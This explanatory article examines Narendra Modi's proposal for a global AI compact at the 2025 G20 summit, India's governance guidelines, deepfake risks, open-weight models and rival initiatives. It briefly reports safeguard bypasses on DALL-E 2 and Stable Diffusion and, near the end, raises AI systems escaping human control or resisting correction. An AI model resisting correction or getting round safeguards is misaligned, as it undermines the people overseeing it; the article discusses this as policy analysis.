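# Narendra Modi's remarks on AI governance at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg

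## The G20 and India's position on AI before the summit

On 23 November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the G20 summit in Johannesburg that the world needs a "global compact on AI". He said it should be based on human oversight, safety by design (building safeguards into a system during development), transparency, and strict prohibitions on using AI for crime, terrorism and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to the official English text, PMINDIA's *PM's statement during the G20 Summit session 3*. He did not say who would draft the compact or whether it would be binding.

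### The G20 and who came to Johannesburg

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. G7 finance ministers set it up in 1999, after a run of debt crises in emerging markets, and heads of government have met at least once a year since 2008. Its 19 countries account for about 85% of world output and three quarters of world trade. It has no permanent secretariat and no power to make or enforce law. A different country holds the presidency each year from 1 December, sets the priorities and runs a temporary secretariat. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, do most of the negotiating.

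A G20 summit's main product is the leaders' declaration, a political text without legal force. The G20 works by consensus, so all members must agree on the declaration's wording. A proposal in one leader's speech therefore does not commit the others. It becomes G20 policy only if the declaration includes it or a later presidency takes it up.

The Johannesburg summit, on 22 and 23 November, was the first G20 summit in Africa, and South Africa had made AI for sustainable development one of its priorities for the year. The United States boycotted the summit and sent no representative. President Donald Trump cited claims, which the South African government rejects, of violence against Afrikaners, a white minority in South Africa. China's leader, Xi Jinping, sent his premier, Li Qiang. Vladimir Putin could not attend because South Africa, as a member of the International Criminal Court, would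 have had to arrest him under the court's warrant. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in Putin's office, led the Russian delegation. The leaders of Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia also sent substitutes, so the heads of state or government of seven of the G20's 19 member countries were absent.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that absences on this scale threatened the G20's future relevance. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, disagreed, saying that the countries present held three quarters of the world's people and two thirds of its output, and that their consensus was legitimate. The absences mattered more for AI than for debt or food prices, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The United States was absent, and China sent its second-ranking leader.

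### Modi's earlier calls for international rules

By the Johannesburg summit, Modi had been asking for some kind of international AI rules for more than two years. India held the G20 presidency in 2023, and at the New Delhi summit on 10 September he reminded the other leaders that the group had adopted AI principles in 2019, then proposed going further with "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance". PMINDIA's *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3* gives little detail beyond a promise that India would offer suggestions and a hope that every country would share in the benefits. In the same speech, he asked for global standards on cryptocurrency and cited the Basel rules for banks as a model, but he named no model for AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, suggested an AI body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to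 Bloomberg News' *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023).

Ten weeks later, at a virtual G20 summit on 22 November 2023, Modi used stronger language. India "firmly believes that we should work together on global regulation of A.I.", he said, according to the text PMINDIA published. He also warned of the danger deepfakes pose to individuals and society.

Modi made his most specific proposals on 12 December 2023, when India hosted the summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that works on responsible uses of the technology. *India is committed to responsible and ethical use of AI* (2023), on his website narendramodi.in, gives the full speech. He wanted governments to complete a global framework for the ethical use of AI "within a given time limit", much as they have agreements and protocols on other international issues, and he wanted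 it to cover the testing and deployment of "high-risk or frontier AI tools". He spoke of deepfakes, data theft and the prospect of terrorist organisations getting AI-equipped weapons. He also asked whether a software watermark could identify AI-generated material and how much testing a tool should go through before release. He asked experts in India's central and state governments whether an audit mechanism could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities.

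Modi's speech at the United Nations Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024 was broader and did not mention AI by name. In the PMINDIA (2024) text, he called for "balanced regulation" for the safe and responsible use of technology, and for global digital governance that upholds national sovereignty.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, which he co-chaired with Macron, Modi called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would uphold shared values, address risks and build trust (PMINDIA, 2025). KrASIA's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit* reports him saying that governance is also about promoting innovation. He favoured open-source AI and data sets free of bias, according to Outlook Business' *PM Modi Calls For Developing Open-Source AI To Enhance Trust And Transparency* (2025). He also announced that India would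 host the next summit in the series, which became the AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

At the July 2025 BRICS summit of large emerging economies in Rio de Janeiro, Modi narrowed his request to global standards for verifying the authenticity of digital content, so that people could trace its source. In the copy of the speech from the Embassy of India, Cairo, he also gives equal importance to "resolving concerns and encouraging innovation" in AI governance.

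Modi had already said much of what he said in Johannesburg in these earlier speeches. His GPAI speech two years before had covered deepfakes, terrorism, transparency and auditing. His emphasis had changed, however, from "global regulation" in 2023 to balance and sovereignty in 2024, and then to standards with an equal place for innovation in 2025. The Johannesburg text omits the two most demanding parts of the GPAI speech, the deadline and the testing protocols for frontier AI.

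### An earlier "global AI compact"

Indian policy circles were discussing a "global AI compact" well before Modi raised the idea at the G20. In *Why We Need a Global AI Compact* (2024), Amlan Mohanty, then a fellow at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, described discussions from a technology summit that Carnegie India and India's Ministry of External Affairs had held in December 2023. Mohanty wrote that many participants left asking, "What exactly will a global AI compact achieve?"

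Mohanty gives three reasons for a compact. The first is that it should give developing countries an equal part in the conversation. They want to make the most of AI, while many rich countries concentrate on managing its risks, and delegates from the Global South feared that export controls, licensing requirements and a lack of computing power would hold them back. The second is that a few corporations, most of them Western, control the chips, skilled labour and cloud services that advanced AI needs, and he wants a compact to spread that control more widely. The third is regulatory fragmentation. The United States, the European Union, China and India were each taking a different approach, and Mohanty thought too much divergence would hurt global businesses. A shared understanding of near-term and long-term risks would give national regulators common principles to work from.

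Mohanty assigns roles more concretely in the essay than Modi does in any of his speeches. The G20, which now includes the African Union as a permanent member, would represent the interests of the Global South, and the GPAI would help harmonise rules on data and responsible AI. Engineering and standards organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and the International Organization for Standardization would take part, and the World Intellectual Property Organization would advise. A neutral international body would develop common standards, including safety benchmarks for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products), and update them after regular evaluations. Military AI, trade and labour might eventually need separate forums.

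The shared phrase is not evidence that the essay influenced the speech, and Mohanty describes the compact as something world leaders were already pursuing in several forums. Much of Mohanty's compact is about distribution, through access to computing power, open research and training for workers. Modi raised the same worry about concentration at the start of his Johannesburg speech, but the principles he listed for the compact deal with safety and misuse.

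### India's AI Governance Guidelines

Mohanty later helped write India's domestic policy as a member of the committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025, less than three weeks before the summit. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. A draft from January had received more than 2,500 submissions, and LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a press report, describes the final version as significantly changed.

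The committee starts from seven principles, or "sutras". One is "People First", under which humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". Another is "Innovation over Restraint", under which responsible innovation takes priority over caution, all things being equal. The committee writes that India's general approach is to govern the uses of AI through existing sector regulators, such as the central bank for finance, and not to regulate the underlying technology.

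The committee says companies that develop or deploy AI in India should obey Indian law and be ready to show regulators that they do. It also wants them to adopt voluntary codes and standards, give people a way to report harm, and publish transparency reports on the risks of their systems in India, with sensitive material going to regulators in confidence. It asks them to explore technical tools such as algorithmic auditing and automated bias detection.

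Only the first of these rests on law that already binds everyone. MeitY defines voluntary measures partly by their "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action", and the committee concludes that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It notes, for example, that the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover deepfake impersonation. It recommends amending existing laws where they fit AI badly. The Information Technology Act is more than two decades old and protects "intermediaries" that merely carry other people's content, a category that fits poorly with systems that generate content themselves. The committee also says liability should be graded according to an actor's function, the level of risk and the care it took.

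The committee relies on incentives and reputation instead of penalties. Firms that adopt safeguards might get access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), public certification or technical help. Competitors and civil society would watch for violations. Some voluntary measures could become mandatory "as the industry matures", but regulators should avoid mandatory approvals and licensing unless they are necessary. This approach is in tension with Modi's GPAI speech, in which he wanted international protocols for deploying frontier systems.

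The committee is firmer about human oversight. It recommends making oversight mandatory, especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure, so that a person can review or override a system's output before it does harm. It also recognises a limit that Modi's speeches leave out, which is that no person can keep up with high-speed algorithmic trading, so automatic circuit breakers are needed instead.

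The government gave several reasons for holding off on legislation. Its main goal at this stage is to use AI for economic growth, inclusive development and competitiveness, and the committee worried about burdening a young industry. Voluntary measures can change quickly as risks change, and they can produce evidence for binding rules later. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said at the launch that "our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Mondaq's *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* reports him as saying that the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation for now, and would consult widely and strengthen existing laws.

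Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, calls the approach a bet on self-regulation, which she thinks has a poor record, and doubts that companies will restrain themselves. Her Indian examples include corruption at the now-defunct Medical Council of India. She also cites an assessment of the voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the White House, which found more adversarial testing and watermarking but glaring failures on consumer protection and the use of personal data. She argues that reputation disciplines a company only if its customers can go elsewhere, and India's competition authority has found a handful of large firms dominant at several levels of the AI market.

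Malhotra's article came out on 3 December, ten days after Modi spoke in Johannesburg, and its objection about auditing bears most directly on what he told the G20. She argues that transparency reports and third-party audits mean little without clear audit rules and independent oversight of the auditors. The committee calls for audit trails in critical sectors and lists third-party audits among the ways to encourage voluntary compliance, but it does not settle who may audit a system, against what standard, or what happens when a system fails. It also recommends making complaint mechanisms mandatory, so Malhotra is a little harsh in saying it leaves them entirely to the companies. She is right that it sets no procedure or remedy.

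Sahdev (2025) argues in *India risks becoming an AI rule-taker unless it builds standards fast* that India has no national AI safety standards body and no unified auditing framework, which makes Indian systems for medicine or finance harder to certify abroad and may leave the country following rules that others wrote. India does have an AI Safety Institute, to which the committee assigns drafting standards and testing systems, but enforcement stays with the sector regulators. In a backgrounder of 15 February 2026, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), the government later conceded part of the critics' case, acknowledging that the voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it was still not clear enough how liability should fall on developers, deployers and users.

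## What Modi said on 23 November 2025

Modi spoke at the summit's third session, which covered critical minerals, decent work and AI under the title "A Fair and a Just Future for All". His statement is fewer than 500 words long in English, with about 100 of them on the compact and its accompanying rules. He spoke in Hindi, and the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025) carries a disclaimer that the translation is approximate.

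### The speech in order

Modi began by saying that opportunities and resources were becoming concentrated "in a few hands" while competition over critical technologies intensified, according to the English text on PMIndia, the prime minister's official website. He called this a concern for humanity and an obstacle to innovation. The Hindi word he used for "competition" was *sangharsh*, a stronger word that means struggle or conflict.

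As a remedy, he asked countries to change the kind of technology they promote. He said applications should be human-centric rather than finance-centric, global rather than merely national, and open source rather than exclusive. He did not define these terms, but he seems to have meant that technology should serve its users before its investors, work across borders, and leave others free to use and change it. He was talking about technology in general, and his main example was digital payments. India makes more of them than any other country, which he attributed to these preferences without explaining the connection. His preference for "global" over "national" is also slightly at odds with his defence of national sovereignty at the United Nations in 2024.

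He said India's approach to AI has three pillars: equitable access, "population-scale skilling" (training people in very large numbers) and responsible deployment. On access, he cited the India-AI Mission, a government programme building shared computing power so that AI's benefits reach "every district and every language". PIB, the government's press office, put the programme's budget at ₹10,300 crore (103 billion rupees) over five years and the size of the shared computing facility at 18,693 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models.

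He turned to misuse only after this, and offered the global compact as his answer to it. He said that its principles "should include" oversight, safety by design, transparency and the strict prohibitions, which leaves room for others. In separate sentences, he added that AI systems that affect human life, security or public trust must be responsible and auditable and, "most importantly", that the ultimate responsibility for decisions must always remain with human beings. Yet neither rule is in his list of the compact's principles, so it is unclear whether a country that joined the compact would be committing to them.

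He then invited every G20 country to the AI Impact Summit, whose Sanskrit theme he translated as "welfare for all, happiness for all". He also said countries should move quickly from the "jobs of today" to the "capabilities of tomorrow". The only measure he linked to this shift was talent mobility, or making it easier for skilled people to work across borders. He hoped the G20 would develop a global framework for it in the coming years.

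### Bans, restrictions and "prevention of misuse"

The government published the speech in several forms. PMIndia has the Hindi text, the translation and a short press summary of the session. New India Samachar (2025), a government magazine, ran its own account in its 16–31 December issue. The versions differ on points that matter for turning the speech into rules.

| Version | Deepfakes, crime and terrorism | Auditing | Decisions |
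|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi text | "Strict *pratibandh*" | Systems that affect life, security or public trust must be responsible and auditable | Final responsibility stays with humans |
| Official translation | "Strict prohibitions" | As in the Hindi | "Ultimate responsibility" stays with humans |
| Press summary | "Prevention of misuse" | Nothing | Humans should make "the ultimate decision" |
| Government magazine | Nothing | AI systems "must be made accountable" | "Ultimate responsibility" stays with humans |

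Modi spoke in Hindi but used English words for most of the compact's terms (oversight, safety by design, transparency and "auditable"). The exception was *pratibandh*, which the Hindi dictionary entry in Wisdom Library's *Pratibandh* defines as "restriction; ban; proviso; condition". The accompanying adjective, "strict", suggests a ban but doesn't settle the meaning. The official translators chose "prohibitions", and Business Standard's editorial *An AI compact* (2025) has "firm bans". But The Tribune's *PM Modi calls for global compact on AI to prevent misuse* and Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* both quote him as asking for "strict restrictions".

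Modi used the softer word, "restrictions", in his own English posts on X. Lokmat Times' *PM Modi calls for global AI compact at G20 summit* (2025) quotes him as saying that countries need to create a compact "and also place strict restrictions" on the three uses. This wording presents the restrictions as an addition to the compact, whereas in the speech they are one of its principles. Either word is a fair translation, and the prime minister's side used both, so nobody can tell from the texts alone which he meant.

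The choice between a ban and a restriction matters much more for deepfakes than for crime and terrorism, which are illegal with or without AI. A ban on every realistic fake would prohibit political satire, films that make an actor look younger, and dubbed lectures that change the speaker's lip movements to match the new language. A restriction could permit all three with a label or the consent of the person shown.

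The press summary's phrase, "prevention of misuse", is weaker than either because it describes an aim without specifying any use that the compact would forbid. The IANS news agency story *AI must translate into global good* follows the summary closely, so people who read only that story would not have learned that Modi mentioned deepfakes.

### Responsibility for a decision, and the decision itself

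The press summary also changes the rule about human authority. Modi wanted people to keep the ultimate responsibility for decision-making, while in the summary they should make the ultimate decision. For example, if a bank's fraud software freezes a customer's card by mistake, the bank can satisfy a rule about responsibility by explaining the mistake and paying for the harm. A rule about decisions would require an employee to approve the freeze.

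For anything fast or dangerous, the rule about decisions is much stricter than a rule about responsibility. It would forbid a weapon that selects and fires on a target by itself, while a rule about responsibility might allow the weapon as long as a commander was accountable for it. But the rule about decisions is weaker at assigning blame. A clerk who approves hundreds of automated recommendations an hour makes the final decision every time, and the rule doesn't settle whether the clerk, the employer or the software company should be liable when one is wrong.

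The Hindi phrase is slightly ambiguous because "final responsibility for taking decisions" can mean either accountability for them or the job of taking them, and whoever wrote the summary may have understood it the second way. The official translation and the magazine both kept "responsibility". The rest of the speech also fits accountability better, because requiring effective human oversight would add little if a person already had to make every final decision.

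Modi limited the auditing rule to AI systems that affect life, security or public trust. New India Samachar instead wrote that AI systems do affect these things and "therefore must be made accountable", which extends the duty to AI in general and drops the word "auditable".

### What each principle would require

Modi did not explain the principles, and a different party would be responsible for carrying out each one. Human oversight falls mostly on the organisation that uses a system. It needs staff who can see what the system is doing, have time to notice an error and have the authority to stop it. A reviewer who may not overrule the system does not provide "effective" oversight.

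Developers are responsible for safety by design. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI applied this to DALL-E 2, an image generator from April 2022. OpenAI reported that it had filtered explicit material out of the training data, brought in outside testers to attack the model, blocked prompts that named celebrities and checked the generated images. Researchers later bypassed these safeguards to make some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no one who used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

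Transparency can mean telling viewers that a picture is AI-made, or telling outsiders how a developer built and tested a model. To learn about testing, outsiders often depend on what developers choose to publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), for example, looked for the safeguards on popular downloadable models in developers' technical reports and model cards, the documents that describe a model. An auditor also needs logs, test results and access to the system, and a legal right to insist on them.

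Governments would have to enforce any prohibition, which means defining the forbidden use, finding the offender and having a court with jurisdiction. Final human responsibility also requires law, because "human beings" doesn't specify who is responsible when one company trained a model, another adapted it and a third deployed it.

### A fake video of a candidate

Suppose that a week before an election, someone downloads a video model, makes a clip of a candidate admitting to taking bribes, and posts it from abroad for voters to see.

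Something similar happened before the American midterm elections of November 2026. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes videos aimed at two Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. One imitates a newscast and uses photographs of Brown's former staff. In the other, a supposed former student of Talarico's speaks confidingly to the camera. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, thinks the videos probably come from Storm-1516, a Russian network. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond, and has denied interfering in American elections in the past. The Associated Press did not identify the software used to make the videos, so the case is evidence about how such clips spread, but not about downloadable models.

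In the invented case, the developer of the model would have the first chance to act, through safety by design. It could test the model for this kind of abuse, build in a filter that blocks depictions of real politicians, and add a hidden watermark to every clip. Leaving material out of the training data works reasonably well against pornography, because a model trained without nudity generates it poorly. It would help less here, because any good video model can show a person talking to a camera. The candidate's face is also easy to supply. Kamachee and colleagues note that DreamBooth, a 2022 tool, could train an image model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs.

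Transparency depends on the person who made the clip, who wants viewers to believe it and will not label it. Even campaign groups that operate openly often omit the label. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project found 220 political advertisements in the 2026 campaign that used AI, and that only 27% of them carried a disclaimer. No federal rule required one.

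A label does not settle whether an advertisement is acceptable, either. A Republican-aligned group made a video of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, with a fabricated family photo and a board game whose cards bore slogans such as "Death to America". The video carried a disclaimer, so a compact that only required disclosure would have allowed it, but an outright ban on deepfakes would not have. In a survey that eNCA also cites, 73% of respondents thought it unacceptable for a campaign to generate any images or video with AI, and 95% objected to a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. A government that wanted to ban deepfakes would have to decide whether that meant all AI-generated images and video or something narrower, such as fabricated statements.

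Human oversight is useful on the social network, where a moderator can check the clip and take it down, but it achieves nothing at the video model, where the person using it has full control and is getting the result they intended. X removed the first posts of the Brown and Talarico videos and suspended the accounts, but copies stayed online elsewhere, some with hundreds of shares.

Software can do only part of the moderator's job. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. Specialists such as Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, do better. He concluded that AI had probably generated or altered both Senate videos, but people had already seen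 them by then.

An audit would help at the same point. A social media platform's records can show which accounts pushed a clip and whether the recommendation system amplified it. Linvill made his attribution in much this way, based on accounts that had also shared the network's earlier material. A model run on a private computer leaves no record that an auditor can demand.

That leaves prohibition and final responsibility. The candidate's country can outlaw the clip and order companies within its reach to remove it, but it cannot arrest someone abroad without the other government's help. An international compact could make that help easier to get. If both countries used the same definition of a criminal deepfake and had promised to share evidence, the police in one could act on a complaint from the other. This would work against a freelance fraudster, but not against an operation that the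 other government runs or tolerates. The rule that responsibility stays with humans does not help in practice, because everyone already agrees that the person who made the clip is to blame and the difficulty is reaching that person.

### Open source and the ban

The example would go differently if the model ran only on its developer's servers. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories. Ahmed recounts that OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, although real outlets had already published some of the copy. OpenAI could do this because the operatives were using its service, where it can see requests and close accounts. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training, which are all anyone needs to run it), it can't see what people ask their own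 copies to do or cut off their access.

Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released for download in August 2022, shows how little the usual precautions achieve once a model can be downloaded. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. Users could easily switch off the filter, and Kamachee and colleagues consider licence terms "effectively unenforceable" for a model of this kind. Versions of it became effective tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed once weights are public, so it also calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

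Kamachee and colleagues do not conclude that a ban is hopeless, because models pass through a few developers and distribution sites before they reach the many people who adapt and misuse them. Developers can curate training data and add safeguards that take effort to remove, and the sites can take down versions built for abuse. These measures will not stop everyone, but the researchers argue that making misuse harder reduces harm. Their evidence concerns sexual imagery, where the abuse comes from large numbers of people with little skill. These obstacles would probably do less to protect an election, because one convincing clip may be enough and a state agency can afford the engineers to get round them.

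The case for openness starts from the complaint that opened Modi's speech. If a handful of companies own the best models and rent out access, they set the price, decide which languages get attention and can cut customers off. A university or hospital that has the weights can adapt the model to a local language and keep its data on its own machines. Outside researchers can test the model directly without the owner's permission, which makes auditing easier, although the weights do not reveal what the training data contained.

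The same models also serve harmless and harmful users. Kamachee and colleagues counted videos made with popular open models on Civitai, a site where people share image and video models. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the rest. The skew towards explicit use was larger on Reddit, but judging by the Civitai figures, a government that suppressed Wan would mostly be taking away a general-purpose tool. Keeping models closed isn't a complete answer either, since the Brennan Center's tests also found significant flaws in the safeguards of popular chatbots.

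Modi did not say how he would reconcile his two wishes. A compact could accommodate both by prohibiting acts instead of tools, and by asking developers to test a model before they release it, while they still control it. Strictly, he did not have to reconcile them, because he named open source as one of his three general preferences, not as one of the compact's principles. A country could therefore accept every principle and keep all its models closed.

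Some accounts merged the two. In *Common AI framework key to future development*, Mehta (2025) wrote that Modi had called for a compact to make AI "human-centred, open-source, and inclusive", and Open Source For You's *PM Modi Urges G20 To Adopt Open Source AI For Global Good* presents open-source AI frameworks as a way to prevent misuse. In this merged version, the compact would commit its members to spreading the tools whose misuse it forbids.

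### What Modi left out

Modi did not specify the compact's legal form or who would draft it, and he did not define "deepfake" or "auditable". He named no body to check compliance or settle disputes, suggested no penalty for a country that ignored the compact, and set no date. A speech of a few minutes has little room for these details, and diplomats normally work them out later, so their absence shows only that the proposal was at an early stage.

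He also said nothing about AI systems escaping human control. Every danger he named for the compact to address involves a person using AI to do harm. Human oversight could cover a system that resists correction, but it would require much more than a reviewer with a stop button. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate section on loss of control. It calls for tests of whether a model could undermine human control, clear red lines, and ways to verify the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI.

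### The six proposals India listed

The compact was not among the ideas that India formally put to the summit. The government's release of 22 November, on narendramodi.in (2025), lists six of them:

- a repository of traditional knowledge
- a programme to create a million certified trainers in Africa
- a team of health experts for emergencies
- a partnership to share satellite data with developing countries
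- an initiative on recycling critical minerals
- an initiative against the links between drug trafficking and terrorism

The release came out a day before the AI session and could hardly have included the compact, so later sources are better evidence. New India Samachar printed the same six initiatives in its December issue, and its account of the third session leaves out the compact. Sansad TV, the Indian parliament's channel, mentioned the six ideas and the three contrasts in its programme notes, but not the compact. A Tribune report counts "AI governance" among the themes of the six initiatives, but none of the official six deals with it.

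Modi also worded his call for the compact differently from his proposals for the six initiatives. On the first day he said, "India proposes the G20 Initiative on Countering the Drug–Terror Nexus", in the translation from the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, and said it would bring together instruments of finance, governance and security. Of the compact he said only that "we need" one, without giving the task to the G20 or anyone else. Talent mobility was not one of the six either, but he asked the G20 by name to develop the framework for it. In its press summary, the government wrote that he had "proposed" that framework but "called for" the compact.

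## How governments and commentators responded

The leaders adopted their declaration at the opening of the summit on 22 November, the day before Modi spoke about AI, so his remarks could not change it. G20 leaders usually adopt it at the end. South African officials said the United States, which was boycotting the summit, had pressed them not to adopt a declaration without an American delegation present, according to a CBS News report, *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration* (2025). A spokesman for South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said the text "can't be renegotiated", according to StratNews Global's *G20 Adopts Declaration As Summit Begins* (2025).

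The unusual timing probably did Modi little harm. Sherpas settle most of a declaration's wording before the leaders arrive, so even a speech on the first morning would have come late. India could have raised the compact during those negotiations, but did not include it in the six ideas it listed on 22 November. The compact's absence from the declaration is therefore weak evidence of what other governments thought of it.

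The spokesman, Vincent Magwenya, said the members present had adopted the declaration unanimously, but Argentina said it did not endorse the declaration. So neither Argentina nor the United States has made even a political commitment to its provisions on AI.

### The declaration's section on AI

Four of the 122 paragraphs in the text the G20 (2025) adopted deal with AI. In them, the leaders reaffirm the G20's AI principles and promise to promote international cooperation and "further discussions". They also recognise the role of the United Nations "alongside other relevant existing fora". That wording does not support creating a new forum, although governments could negotiate a compact within an existing one.

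Several of Modi's terms were already there:

| Modi's speech | The declaration's section on AI |
|---|---|
| Effective human oversight | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Safety by design | "Safety", with no reference to design |
| Transparency | "Transparency and explainability" |
| Strict prohibitions on AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism | Nothing |
| Auditable systems | "Accountability", but no audits |
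| Ultimate responsibility with human beings | Nothing beyond human oversight |
| A global compact | International cooperation, with a role for the United Nations |

The two texts agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. The declaration lists these terms among a dozen matters that "must be addressed" but does not specify who must address them or how. "Appropriate" oversight is also a looser standard than "effective" oversight, because it lets each government judge how much is enough, whether or not the oversight works.

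The leaders' list is broader than Modi's and includes human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. It also includes "regulation", a word Modi had used about AI in 2023 but avoided in Johannesburg.

Elsewhere in the declaration, "compact" occurs only in references to the Compact with Africa, a G20 programme to attract investment to African countries. The leaders do not mention deepfakes, and their one sentence condemning terrorism has nothing to do with technology. They come closest to Modi's worry about criminals in the part on finance, where they support work on "emerging technologies and associated risks" by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and terrorist financing. But the risks they name there come from decentralised finance, stablecoins and direct payments between users, not from AI.

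StratNews Global, an Indian outlet, credits India with shaping much of the leaders' declaration and treats the commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as part of India's digital vision. The claim about AI is hard to support, since Japan's prime minister used the same three adjectives the next day to describe her own country's policy. The case is stronger for digital public infrastructure, such as shared payment and identity systems, which India has promoted for years and the leaders also praise.

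The most practical item on AI was South Africa's AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. The leaders welcomed the initiative, which is meant to help African countries get computing power, trained people, representative data sets and infrastructure, and develop AI capabilities under their own control. They encouraged contributions of money and expertise but pledged no sum. They also noted that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had set up a facility to help governments write AI policy.

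These measures have more to do with the opening of Modi's speech, where he complained that technology was becoming concentrated in a few hands, than with his compact. The G20 had a programme on access that countries could contribute to, but only a list of subjects on safety.

### What other leaders offered

The session in which Modi spoke lasted about three hours and also had to cover critical minerals and jobs. According to the official Japanese summary, *G20 Johannesburg Summit* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), many members stressed the importance of international cooperation on AI. They evidently shared Modi's general aim, but agreeing to cooperate is much easier than agreeing to new rules, and several leaders had their own projects to promote.

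Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced a voluntary international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, including generative models. The code partly overlaps with Modi's calls for safety by design and transparency. Takaichi also supported the AI for Africa Initiative and promised more AI training for Africans. She said that countries need a safe and trustworthy AI "ecosystem", with measures against information security risks, to promote innovation.

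South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke of laying a foundation for the fair use of AI and critical resources, according to the Korean Cultural Center. Others gave priority to minerals. António Costa, the president of the European Council, opened his *Remarks by President António Costa at G20 Session III* by saying he would focus on them, and warned against countries using export restrictions as a weapon. Verdélio's (2025) report for Brazil's public news agency led with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's warning about sovereignty over the knowledge and added value that come from critical minerals.

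The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was clearer about who should make the rules. Its *Statement submitted to Session Three* (2025) called for the United Nations to keep an important role in defining international AI governance and to overcome its "current fragmentation". It also asked the G20 for a collective commitment to risk-based, people-centred and innovation-friendly governance. Modi could have accepted all of this, but he had not proposed that the United Nations or any other body make the rules.

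The Japanese summary, the official Chinese account of the session and the South Centre's statement all omit Modi's compact. The omissions are not a sign that Japan, China or the South Centre rejected it. Governments publish such accounts mainly to record what their own leader said, and the Japanese summary has one sentence on everyone else. The South Centre submitted its statement in writing and may have finished it before Modi spoke.

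Ramaphosa's silence on AI is even less informative, because he also left out the AI for Africa Initiative, which his own government had proposed and the other leaders had just welcomed. *Closing remarks by President Cyril Ramaphosa at the G20 Leaders' Summit* covers debt, disasters, climate finance and minerals but does not mention AI.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, came closest to making a competing offer. In the third session he asked the G20 to share research, narrow the gap in access to AI and improve the rules that govern it, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Li Qiang Attends the Second and Third Sessions* (2025). He then invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization.

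The organisation did not yet exist. Li had announced the plan at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and President Xi Jinping had taken it to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 1 November. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi wanted members to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

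On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it is headquartered. The agreement commits them to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter, taking a "people-centered approach" and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia signed, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. The organisation therefore includes at least four G20 members, counting China. Neither outlet names a G7 member among the signatories.

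The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology. Modi had opened his speech with a similar complaint.

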